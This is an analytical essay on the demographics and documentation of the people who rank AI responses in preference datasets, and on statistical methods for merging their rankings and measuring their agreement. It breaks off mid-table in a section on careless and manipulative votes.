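There appears to be no systematic audit of how preference datasets document the people who did the ranking. The closest thing is a comparison of three datasets that Zhang and colleagues made to introduce their own. It includes HH, an early Anthropic dataset with 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The data don't show who made which comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell whether, for example, five people did half the work.

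The comparison is useful but covers only features on which Community Alignment does well, such as size, languages and written reasons. It has no rows for dates, consent or withdrawal. Zhang and colleagues call their dataset the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompt. OpenAssistant had collected three rankings per item two years earlier, so the claim holds only for released rankings.

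Kirk and colleagues had criticised earlier datasets for leaving out ranker identifiers and demographics. They published PRISM with a data statement, a structured account of who took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what went wrong. The statement records, for example, that attacks on the website on 28 November and 1 December 2023 may have interrupted some conversations, which is a likely explanation for any unusually short ones from those days.

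According to OpenAI, three of CoVal's four responses to each prompt represented different opinions, and the fourth was an additional answer from GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues instead describe four responses drawn at random from a set that simulated different viewpoints. The difference affects how to interpret the votes, because an ordinary answer among three opinionated ones may win just by being less extreme. Response A to the beef question looks like such an answer, but users of the data can't check because the released records don't show which model wrote each response.

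## Who the rankers are

OpenAssistant's files don't identify its rankers, so the best evidence about its more than 13,500 volunteers is a survey that 270 of them answered. Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of respondents identified as male and that their median age was 26. They varied much more in education and knowledge of AI. About 57% had worked on other community projects.

The figures describe only 2% of the volunteers, who were not a random sample because a survey advertised on Discord mostly reaches people who are active there at the time. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they discuss the dataset's limitations they give 89.1% as the share of men among all annotators. The true share could be quite different. If 75% of the volunteers were men, men would make up 89% of the respondents if they were 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to respond. That is a large difference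 in response rates, but it is possible if the Discord channel was more male than the website.

The survey also counts each respondent once, however much they contributed. Someone who ranked 2,000 sets of replies counts as much toward the median age as someone who ranked two, but has a thousand times as much influence on a reward model.

The languages are better documented because each message has a language tag. According to OpenAssistant, 45% of the messages in the first release are in English and 27% in Spanish, while 22 of the 35 languages have fewer than 1,000 messages each. Catalan has more than three times as many messages as Arabic, so the mix reflects where the project was publicised rather than how many people speak each language.

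### When a few people do most of the work

Köpf and colleagues found that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, and warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented. They show the distribution in a chart without giving the shares. A useful summary of such a distribution is the effective number of contributors:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

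Here *w_i* is the share of the votes that person *i* supplied. If 101 people contribute equally, the effective number is 101. If one person instead supplies half the votes and the other 100 supply 0.5% each, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 100 × 0.000025 = 0.2525, so the effective number is 1/0.2525, or about 4. If each person has one fixed opinion, the average vote in this second dataset is about as uncertain as an average over four people. Recruiting more volunteers would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 4 while one person supplies half the votes.

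People are less predictable than that, and a heavy voter's hundredth vote still adds some information. The correlation ρ between one person's choices, which also appears in the formula for effective sample size, allows for this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-\rho}{n} + \dfrac{\rho}{N_{\text{eff}}}}$$

With 1,000 votes and ρ = 0.05, the uneven group's votes carry as much information as 74 independent ones. If the 101 people had voted equally often, the figure would be 692.

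A developer who has ranker identifiers can limit the damage by giving less weight to the most active voters. If the heavy voter counts only twice as much as each of the others, the effective number of voters rises from 4 to about 100. But if the heavy voter is also the most careful one, this discounts the best votes in the dataset.

Feedback from paid workers can also be concentrated among a few people. For its 2022 study of human feedback, the source of the HH dataset, Anthropic mainly hired American workers from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies choose training data, Anthropic selected the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. As a result, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Even if those 28 contributed equally, the effective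 number of workers was at most about 44, however many others supplied the rest.

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's participants with those of earlier studies, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAssistant's survey is added here:

| Project | People who described themselves | Male | Under 35 | Living in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 270 of over 13,500 | 89% | At least half | Not reported |
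| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 | 47% | 74% | 17% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 28, the main contributors | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| PRISM | All 1,500 | 50% | 50% | 26% |

Of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, 22% lived in the Philippines and 22% in Bangladesh. Companies have since become less open about who their workers are. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed only the kinds of tasks workers do and that it works with several data platforms, which hire and manage them.

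### What is known about Arena's visitors

By January 2024, LMSYS had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with no other language above 2%. LMSYS expected its users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", but this was a guess based on who would want to try new models. To look for suspicious voting, it treated each internet address as one user. People who share an office address therefore count as one user, and someone who votes from home and from a phone may count as two.

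The site has grown so much since then that the 2024 description may no longer fit. A company press release from January 2026, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, cites more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Later that year, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. An audience of that size must include many people who are neither hobbyists nor researchers. But these figures don't show the users' age, education or occupation, or how many votes come from the most active users.

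Arena also collects only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The people who vote may differ from those who read the answers and leave, so even a good survey of Arena's visitors would not necessarily describe its rankers.

### How PRISM chose its participants

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to avoid this uncertainty. The paper's summary describes 1,500 participants "from 75 countries", which refers to where they were born. They lived in only 38 countries.

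All the rankers came from Prolific, a company that connects researchers with paid participants. Nearly half were in two samples, one for the United States and one for the United Kingdom, that Prolific matched to a simplified census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 31 smaller studies, nearly all of which covered one country each, and set quotas so that no region would dominate. Participants had to be fluent in English, and the researchers tried to recruit only people living in the country where they were born, to avoid a sample of expatriates.

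Prolific's pool of workers limited what the quotas could achieve. All of its eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of PRISM's Middle Eastern participants were from Israel. Nobody in the sample lived in India or China. About 65% of the participants were white, and 59% had a university degree. The sample is more varied than earlier ones but far from representative of the world's population.

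Participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the task and earned £9 an hour. They first filled in the survey, which asked about their background, their use of AI and how they thought a model should behave. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and the average importance ratings for these qualities were 86 to 89 out of 100. Ratings for whether a model should reflect the user's values varied widely around an average of 54.

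The 1,396 people who went on to the second stage were asked to have six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at a time. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses.

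### What changes with the choice of raters

In the first of three case studies using the data, Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether a person's identity predicted their choice of topic. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people asked more about gender, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Of the effects the researchers tested, 11% were statistically significant. That is well above the 1% expected by chance at the study's threshold, but most combinations of identity and topic showed no clear link. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as diverse as a random draw of participants would have been.

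The second case study ranked the models, which date from 2023, by the ratings of different groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

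Some of the regional changes are probably chance. Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models using repeated random samples of 100 people, and found that the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily. Only 60 of PRISM's participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa. If the top ranks can change between random samples of 100 people, a seven-place fall among 60 people is weak evidence of an Asian preference.

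In the third study, researchers examined who benefits when one group chooses the model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American or British sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the rest of the sample. Small groups more often picked a model that others liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose worse models for people who weren't men than representative groups of 100 did.

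Groups of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than the models representative groups chose, but suited non-white participants worse. This complicates the case for representative samples, because a developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the all-white groups.

No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four responses in an opening round, well above the 25% expected from random choice. The study let groups choose among finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on each group's feedback.

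### Reweighting by group

If a dataset has too few people from some group, a developer can give their votes more weight. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Take 100 rankers, 90 men and 10 women, who compare two responses:

| | Sample share | Population share | Weight per person | Prefer response A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 60% |
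| Women | 10% | 50% | 5 | 30% |

Without weights, 57 of the 100 rankers prefer A (54 men and 3 women). With men and women weighted equally, A's share is the average of 60% (men) and 30% (women), or 45%, so B wins.

Each woman now counts nine times as much as each man. If one of the ten women clicks the wrong button, the result moves by five percentage points. Applying the formula for the effective number of contributors to these weights gives 10,000/277.8 = 36, so the corrected estimate is as uncertain as an unweighted one from 36 people. The correction also assumes that the ten women who joined think like the women who didn't. Women who volunteer for an AI project may have more in common with the men on the project than with other women, and weighting can't correct for that difference.

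The calculation fails for a group with no members in the sample, because it would divide by zero. When Kirk and colleagues tried to bring PRISM's two national samples closer to the census, they found no Asian women aged 45 to 54, "so we cannot add them retrospectively". Small groups were also a problem, because a census-matched sample of 300 should contain 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and researchers can only include one or none. Rebalancing reduced the UK sample from 283 eligible participants to 243 and the US sample from 297 to 230, and some groups still differed from the census by about 7 percentage points.

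A statistical model can fill some gaps. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Its statistical model estimates a basic score for each AI model, then adds separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, weighted by census shares. It can predict the preferences of older Asian conservatives, even if none took part, by combining the preferences of older people, Asian people and conservatives. The prediction is right only if the three effects simply add up, and checking that requires data from older Asian conservatives. The model also has no adjustment for a category that is missing entirely, such as people who speak no English.

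### Differences between groups and within them

Petrova and colleagues found that rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over. They conclude that tuning models on feedback from a narrow, tech-savvy group risks leaving out everyone else, and criticise Arena for relying on anonymous, self-selected users. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to selected participants, so the company gains if developers accept this argument. The data support the argument for age, though differences in rank exaggerate the effect somewhat. Many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score could move one several places.

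Comparisons between smaller groups need particular care. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE's votes on 15 models to compare ethnic groups, and the smallest group has 1,392 votes. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so this group has about 13 votes per pair. If 60% of a group truly prefers the first model of a pair, a majority of 13 votes will still go to the second about 23% of the time. Two groups with identical tastes would therefore often seem to disagree.

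Other evidence suggests that demographics matter less. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between actions in everyday situations, with ten raters per situation. All the demographic groups recorded chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. Groups with similar overall rates could still disagree about particular situations. The YouGov survey behind Community Alignment also found small differences between countries and wide differences within them.

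These findings are compatible. Suppose that 60% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer response A to response B. A ranking based only on younger people would put A first, although most older people prefer B. But two younger people chosen at random disagree 48% of the time, and a younger and an older person disagree 51% of the time, so knowing someone's age barely helps predict whether they will agree with you. Demographics can therefore decide which response wins overall and still be a poor way to predict what any one person wants, which is a reason to keep individual rankings as well as group averages.

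### Representative rankers can still be careless

Even a well-chosen sample can include people who vote without reading the responses. HUMAINE used a small OpenAI model to monitor conversations and warn participants who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. Petrova and colleagues removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample. That suggests most participants made some effort to chat, but someone can write sensible messages and then vote without comparing the answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some PRISM participants may have given an offensive model a high score because it would be more fun to talk to.

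If some groups rank less carefully than others, the difference can also look like one of taste. Suppose 70% of every group prefers response A, but half the people in one group click at random. That group's measured preference for A falls to 60%, and a researcher who compared only the totals might conclude that the group likes A less.

An unrepresentative crowd can still rank fairly well. LMSYS asked Berkeley graduate students to fact-check the responses in a sample of early Arena comparisons and spend three to five minutes on each. The visitors' votes agreed with the students' 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS attributed most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The comparisons paired GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, so the better answer was often obvious, and today's models would be harder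 to tell apart.

For questions with a checkable answer, a developer should probably pay for careful rankers first, since a wrong date is wrong for every age group. The mix of rankers matters more for advice about religion or family, where a careful ranker from one group can't represent the views of another.

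## Merging several people's rankings into one

Even careful rankers from the same group often order the same replies differently, so a project that wants one order per prompt has to combine their rankings. OpenAssistant merged its volunteers' rankings into a consensus rank, the single order in its published files. Köpf and colleagues treated the problem as an election, with the replies as candidates and the rankers as voters.

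### Ranked pairs

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed the rule that OpenAssistant adapted, which is called ranked pairs. It works in four steps:

1. For each pair of responses, count how many rankers put each one ahead.
2. Sort the pairs by the size of the majority, largest first.
3. Go down the list and accept each majority, unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted (A above B, B above C, C above A).
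4. Read the order off the accepted majorities.

Köpf and colleagues give an example in which two rankers choose the order A, B, C and one chooses B, A, C. All three put A above C and B above C, so the method accepts those results first. It then accepts A above B, which two of the three support and which doesn't contradict the results already accepted. The consensus ranking is A, B, C.

Step 3 has no work to do in that example. It does if the rankers disagree like this:

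| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker 1 | A | B | C |
| Ranker 2 | B | C | A |
| Ranker 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three rankers put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each ranker is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. All three majorities are two to one, so sorting them by size doesn't determine which to accept first. The method accepts the first two it processes and rejects the third. Depending on which two come first, the result is ABC, BCA or CAB. These are the three rankers' own orders, so the merged ranking is in effect one ranker's order, chosen by the tie-breaking rule.

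Any cycle among three responses and three rankers has this problem. Suppose all three rankers put A above B. The two who put B above C must then also put A above C, so C can't beat A and there is no cycle. The majorities in a three-ranker cycle are therefore all 2–1, and sorting them by strength never changes the result. Sorting needs at least seven rankers to resolve a three-way cycle completely. For example, if three rankers order the responses A, B, C, two order them B, C, A, and two order them C, A, B, then A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2, and C beats A 4–3. The method drops C's win over A because it is the weakest majority.

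Köpf and colleagues do not specify a tie-breaking rule in their description of the method. If the code took tied pairs in the order the database stored the replies, one reply would win for a reason unrelated to its quality. Under Tideman's original rule, all candidates that could win under some way of breaking the ties are tied for first, which here means all three replies.

Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, instead use one voter's ranking to break ties. If ranker 1 is the tie-breaker here, the rule takes the pairs in the order A–B, A–C, B–C. It accepts A above B, then C above A, so it has to reject B above C. The final order is C, A, B, which oddly puts the tie-breaker's least favourite response at the top. This is because the tie-breaker's ranking sets only the order in which the rule takes the pairs, while the majority still decides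 each pair.

None of this should affect many of OpenAssistant's ranks. If three people ordered three replies at random, they would produce a cycle one time in 18, and cycles should be rarer among people who read the replies, since they should agree more than chance. Under the project's later settings, a prompt had at most two replies, so cycles were impossible and the ranked pairs method amounted to a simple majority vote.

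### How much a majority vote helps

If each ranker independently picks the better reply with probability *p*, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. Tripling the work therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%.

The gain is smaller if rankers make the same mistakes. Suppose that one pair in five includes a fluent but false reply that fools most people, so that each ranker is right only 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the rest. A single ranker is still right 70% of the time overall, but merging helps much less:

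| Number of rankers | Errors independent | Errors partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

Merging makes the rankings less accurate on the misleading pairs. One ranker is right 30% of the time, a majority of three 22%, and a majority of eleven 8%. With eleven rankers, the false reply wins almost every time in the merged data, which hides the dissent that the individual votes would have shown.

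A project can also get the same majorities with fewer rankings by asking for a third only when the first two disagree. With two replies to compare, a third ranking can't change the winner if the first two agree. The first two disagree 42% of the time when *p* = 0.7, so this method takes 2.42 rankings per pair on average instead of 3. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, make the general case for spending a limited budget this way, since some pairs are more ambiguous than others and some workers more reliable. However, the project no longer learns whether a third person would have dissented on the pairs where the first two agreed.

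### Averaging positions and fitting scores

CoVal used a simpler method, averaging the positions that people gave each response. In Köpf and colleagues' example, A averages 1.33, B 1.67 and C 3, which gives the same order as ranked pairs. In the cycle, every response averages 2, so they tie. A tie seems a fairer summary of three people's complete disagreement than an order that depends on a hidden rule.

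Averaging positions can produce a different winner when near-copies of a response are added, which matters because model-written responses often resemble each other. Suppose two of three rankers prefer response A to response B. Now add two near-copies of B that everyone ranks just below it. The two rankers who prefer A still put it first, but the third now puts it fourth, so A's average position worsens from 1.33 to 2. B's positions are still 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67, so B wins even though no ranker changed their order of A and B.

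Tideman calls such near-copies clones and designed ranked pairs to resist them. In this example, ranked pairs still puts A first because A beats each of the others two to one. But Zavist and Tideman found a case with seven candidates and nine voters in which removing a clone still changes the possible winners. Their tie-breaking rule prevents this.

Clones can also hurt the response they resemble. Tideman recalls running for class treasurer against a girl and nominating her best friend as well. He won with 13 votes to the girl's 12 and her friend's 11. Community Alignment's rankers name only their favourite of four responses, so counting favourites could likewise split the votes between two similar responses and let a different one win.

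Arena merges its votes by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This works well when each item appears in many comparisons, as Arena's models do, but it fails on a single prompt with three rankers. If all three prefer A to C, widening the gap between the two scores always makes the votes more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. A developer has to add a penalty on large scores, or pool prompts as a reward model does.

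Scores fitted to many votes can still depend on very few of them. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that most affected Arena's top places and refitted the scores without them. Dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. Because they chose the most influential votes, dropping the same number at random would be much less likely to have this effect. The result is still a reason for caution about narrow leads. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert rankers and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust.

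The sample code in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published leaderboard software, loads only the two models and the winner from each record, then calculates scores with 95% confidence intervals. Because those fields don't identify the visitor, the intervals can't account for one person having cast many of the votes, and every vote counts equally, however carefully it was cast.

### Giving reliable rankers more weight

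Giving rankers equal votes can be less accurate than following the best ranker alone. Suppose one ranker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time.

If the rankers' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the ranker's accuracy. The 90% ranker's vote then has a weight of 2.2 and the others' votes 0.4 each, so it would take at least six of them to outweigh the expert. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) is also based on the premise that unreliable rankers should not have equal influence. Its model gives each ranker a separate noise level and allows for some adversarial rankers.

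In practice, nobody knows each person's accuracy in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate it from people's disagreements, using doctors' assessments of the same patients. The procedure first merges everyone's answers with equal weight. It then measures how often each person agrees with the merged answers, merges again with more weight on those who agreed more often, and repeats until the results stop changing. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* applies this kind of procedure to rankings and also uses the objects' attributes.

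Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, learn the rankers' quality while merging their pairwise comparisons. A simple way to build this into the Bradley-Terry model is to suppose that ranker *k* gives the answer the scores would predict with probability η_k and the reverse otherwise:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

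When η = 1, this is the ordinary formula. When η = 0.5, the probability is always one half, so that ranker's votes have no effect on the scores. When η is below 0.5, a vote for B counts as evidence for A.

Fitting this formula requires an identifier for each ranker and enough votes from each one. Twenty votes aren't many, because someone who is right 75% of the time will typically get anywhere from 11 to 19 of 20 pairs right, a range that runs from near-random to near-expert. Community Alignment, with a median of 67 comparisons per person, suits the formula better than OpenAssistant or Arena's 2023 release.

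If the data also record which response was on the left, a model can correct for a ranker's habit of favouring one side. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, describe ranker α's choice between a response *i* on the left and a response *j* on the right as

$$Y_{ij}^{\alpha} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma^{\alpha} + \varepsilon_{ij}^{\alpha}$$

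A positive *Y* means the ranker chose the left response. The θs are the responses' scores, γ is the ranker's lean toward the left, and ε is random error. If A's score is 0.3 higher than B's and a ranker's γ is 0.5, then without random error that ranker chooses whichever response is on the left, because *Y* is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 when A is on the left and −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 when B is. The method estimates γ for each ranker and assumes it is zero for most rankers.

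Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes from 150 rankers, 50 of whom favoured one side. It found nearly all 50, and about 10% to 13% of the rankers it flagged did not favour a side, close to the 10% it aimed for. They argue that majority voting is a poor substitute because it needs many votes on every pair and treats each pair separately, so it can miss errors that only show up as contradictions across the whole ranking.

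Weighting by reliability is risky where people differ in values, because the procedure has no independent source of truth and treats agreement with the crowd as accuracy. Suppose eight of ten rankers prefer secular messages of condolence and two prefer religious ones. On a dataset of such prompts, the procedure would score the two as nearly always wrong. Under the formula above, their η would fall below 0.5, and each vote they cast for a religious message would raise the score of the secular one. With a simple majority vote, they would only be outvoted. Reliability weights therefore seem best suited to questions with checkable answers, ideally with some known answers mixed in to test the rankers.

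### What a consensus rank discards

When three rankers compare two replies, a 3–0 result and a 2–1 result produce the same preference pair, but the 3–0 result is more reliable. If the rankers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, 37% of pairs are unanimous, and the winner is the better reply in 93% of those (0.343/0.37). In the other 63%, the winner is the better reply only 70% of the time, the same as with a single ranker, because two of the three votes cancel out. A developer with the vote counts could give the unanimous pairs more weight.

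Merging also exaggerates how strongly people prefer the winner. Suppose 70% of people prefer one kind of answer to another. A reward model trained on individual votes about many such pairs learns a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the project first merges every three votes into one by majority, the favoured kind wins 78.4% of pairs and the gap grows to 1.29. With groups of eleven, the gap would be 2.47.

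The larger gap is an improvement if the 30% who voted the other way made mistakes, because the merged data are then closer to the truth. But if those voters have different tastes, merging has made a moderate preference look like a near-consensus, and the assistant will learn to write for the majority more consistently than the votes justify.

The obvious alternative is to keep the vote shares. If a share *s* of the rankers prefer the first response, and *g* is its score minus the other's, the loss becomes

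$$L = -s\ln\sigma(g) - (1-s)\ln\sigma(-g)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(*g*) equals the vote share *s*. A 2–1 split therefore pulls the gap *g* toward ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas a 3–0 result keeps pushing it up. Developers can do this with existing software by entering the three votes as three separate preference pairs, which gives the same average loss. With only three votes the share is a rough estimate, but over thousands of similar pairs the errors largely cancel.

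### Separate scores for groups

Vote shares still produce one score per response. If disagreement follows group lines, a developer can instead estimate a score for each group and then choose how to combine them:

| | Group 1 (80% of users) | Group 2 (20% of users) | Average over all users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Response B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

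A has the higher average score. A rule that protects the worst-off group would select B, which the larger group rates slightly lower than A and the smaller group rates much higher. The data don't settle which rule to use, and a developer who merges everyone's votes has chosen something like the average without saying so. Someone also has to decide which groups count, and if one of them has too few votes, the result of a rule based on the lowest score will often be due to chance.

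### Several acceptable answers

A ranking also forces people to put one response above another when they might be happy with both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. They argue that merging votes into a single winner hides that many people accept more than one answer.

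To test this, they took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and had a model write questions whose answers might depend on background, such as the use of Malay in private companies. Three models each wrote a response. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context and gave a short reason. The final data cover 20 people and 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority.

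The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't show that they agreed on which ones were good. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The stricter count is slightly better evidence of agreement, because all three people accepted the same two or more responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

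Ties complicate another finding. Picking one winner per prompt gave response A 57 wins, B 36 and C 14, although B had the most acceptances overall (220, against 212 for A and 193 for C). Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that picking a single winner distorts the results. But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, so an arbitrary rule decided them. If that rule favored the response listed first, it could account for much of A's lead.

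The participants' reasons support the argument better than the totals do. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options. These are sensible reasons to like a different answer, but the researchers chose the examples as illustrations and don't say how common such cases are.

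A person can find two responses acceptable and still prefer one of them. Standard preference training is less drastic than the study's single-winner rule because a reward model scores every response and can give two good ones similar scores. A ranking alone doesn't show whether the lower response was nearly as good or unacceptable, but asking people whether each response is acceptable would. Chua and colleagues note that methods designed for diverse preferences may still select one response per prompt, so they don't automatically preserve several acceptable answers.

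### The case for a single order

There are still good reasons to merge. Tideman points out that a vote meant to choose one course of action is incomplete until it produces a unique winner. An assistant faces a similar choice when it has to write one reply to a user it knows nothing about. A single order is also easy to store and works with any training method that takes preference pairs. For factual questions, a second "acceptable" answer may be a popular mistake.

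The argument is weaker for advice and matters of taste, because an assistant doesn't have to give everyone the same reply. It can ask what the user wants or adapt to what they have already said. Sometimes one reply can serve both sides, as an answer explaining both 1957 and 1963 would.

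## Careless votes, dishonest votes and real disagreement

How to merge conflicting rankings depends on why the rankers disagree. One ranker may have clicked without reading, another may have wanted a particular model to win, and two careful people may like different things. The recorded vote looks the same in each case, so developers usually start by measuring how often rankers agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

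Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two rankers choose the same response. Part of it is luck. If two people flip coins to choose between the top two monopsony answers, they will agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes this luck, and the usual measure is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected from chance. Suppose two rankers agree on 65% of two-way choices and each option wins about half the time, so *p_e* is 0.5. Then κ = 0.15/0.5 = 0.30, which means they are 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A negative κ means people agree less often than expected from chance.

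High raw agreement can be mostly luck. If labellers call 90% of messages harmless, two of them will agree by luck on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Lucky agreement also depends on the number of options, and is rarer when labellers can call a tie. The crowdworkers who compared vaccine messages in 2024 had that option and agreed on 57% of their choices, for a kappa of about 0.26. With a balanced two-way choice, the same 57% would give 0.14.

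Kappa doesn't separate mistakes from differences in taste. Suppose every pair has a better response, and each ranker independently picks it with probability *p*. Two rankers then agree with probability *p*² + (1−*p*)², and kappa is (2*p*−1)². A kappa of 0.30 corresponds to *p* = 0.77 and raw agreement of 65%, so each person gets nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but tastes split evenly on 70% of the pairs and everyone agrees on the other 30%. Raw agreement is again 0.35 + 0.30 = 65%, but merging more votes would help only with the mistakes in the first case.

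### OpenAssistant's replies judged again

OpenAssistant released only merged ranks, so the closest substitute for a direct measure of its volunteers' agreement is a laboratory study. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of OpenAssistant replies and chose the better one. The researchers selected 360 English prompts and, for each, the two replies furthest apart in the consensus rank. The participants all had at least a master's degree, read a version of the project's guidelines and could skip prompts they felt unqualified to judge.

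The participants' choices matched the original order 58% of the time, a kappa of about 0.16. This is low, especially for pairs chosen for their contrast. Carelessness is unlikely to explain it, since the participants were in a laboratory with a camera following their eyes, and the replies averaged only 58 words.

The result is about what we would expect if individual rankers were unreliable. Suppose every ranker, in 2023 and in the laboratory, independently picks the better reply 67% of the time. A majority of three volunteers is then right about 75% of the time, and a new reader agrees with that majority on 58% of pairs. But differences in taste would fit the result equally well. Two replies can also be far apart in rank but close in quality, particularly if the prompt had only two or three replies.

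The match also varied between the eight groups of participants, from 42% to 70%. Each group made about 90 judgments, so chance alone would typically move its figure about 5 points from the average. The actual variation was nearly twice that, so the prompts or the people must have differed. The match was 59% on pairs that all three members of a group judged. The paper labels these pairs "unanimous", which probably means only that all three people answered, not that they agreed, because there are 107 such pairs, the number expected if each person had picked 30 of the group's 45 prompts at random.

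Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of long research reports written by AI models, with at least three experts per pair and a majority vote. They first filtered out flawed reports and kept only the two best for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. Careful experts should disagree more on the remaining pairs than the Berkeley students did on early Arena votes (79% to 90% agreement), where the better answer was often obvious. An agreement figure should therefore come with a description of how the project chose its pairs, because easy data can otherwise look better than harder, more useful data.

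### Indifference, manipulation and questions with no better answer

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) traces poor votes on open sites to three sources. Apathetic visitors don't care about the result and vote more or less at random. Adversarial visitors want to raise a particular model's rank. Arbitrary votes come from people who try their best but are judging responses where neither is clearly better.

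To measure the effect of apathy, the researchers took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as true, and replaced some with random ones. They followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
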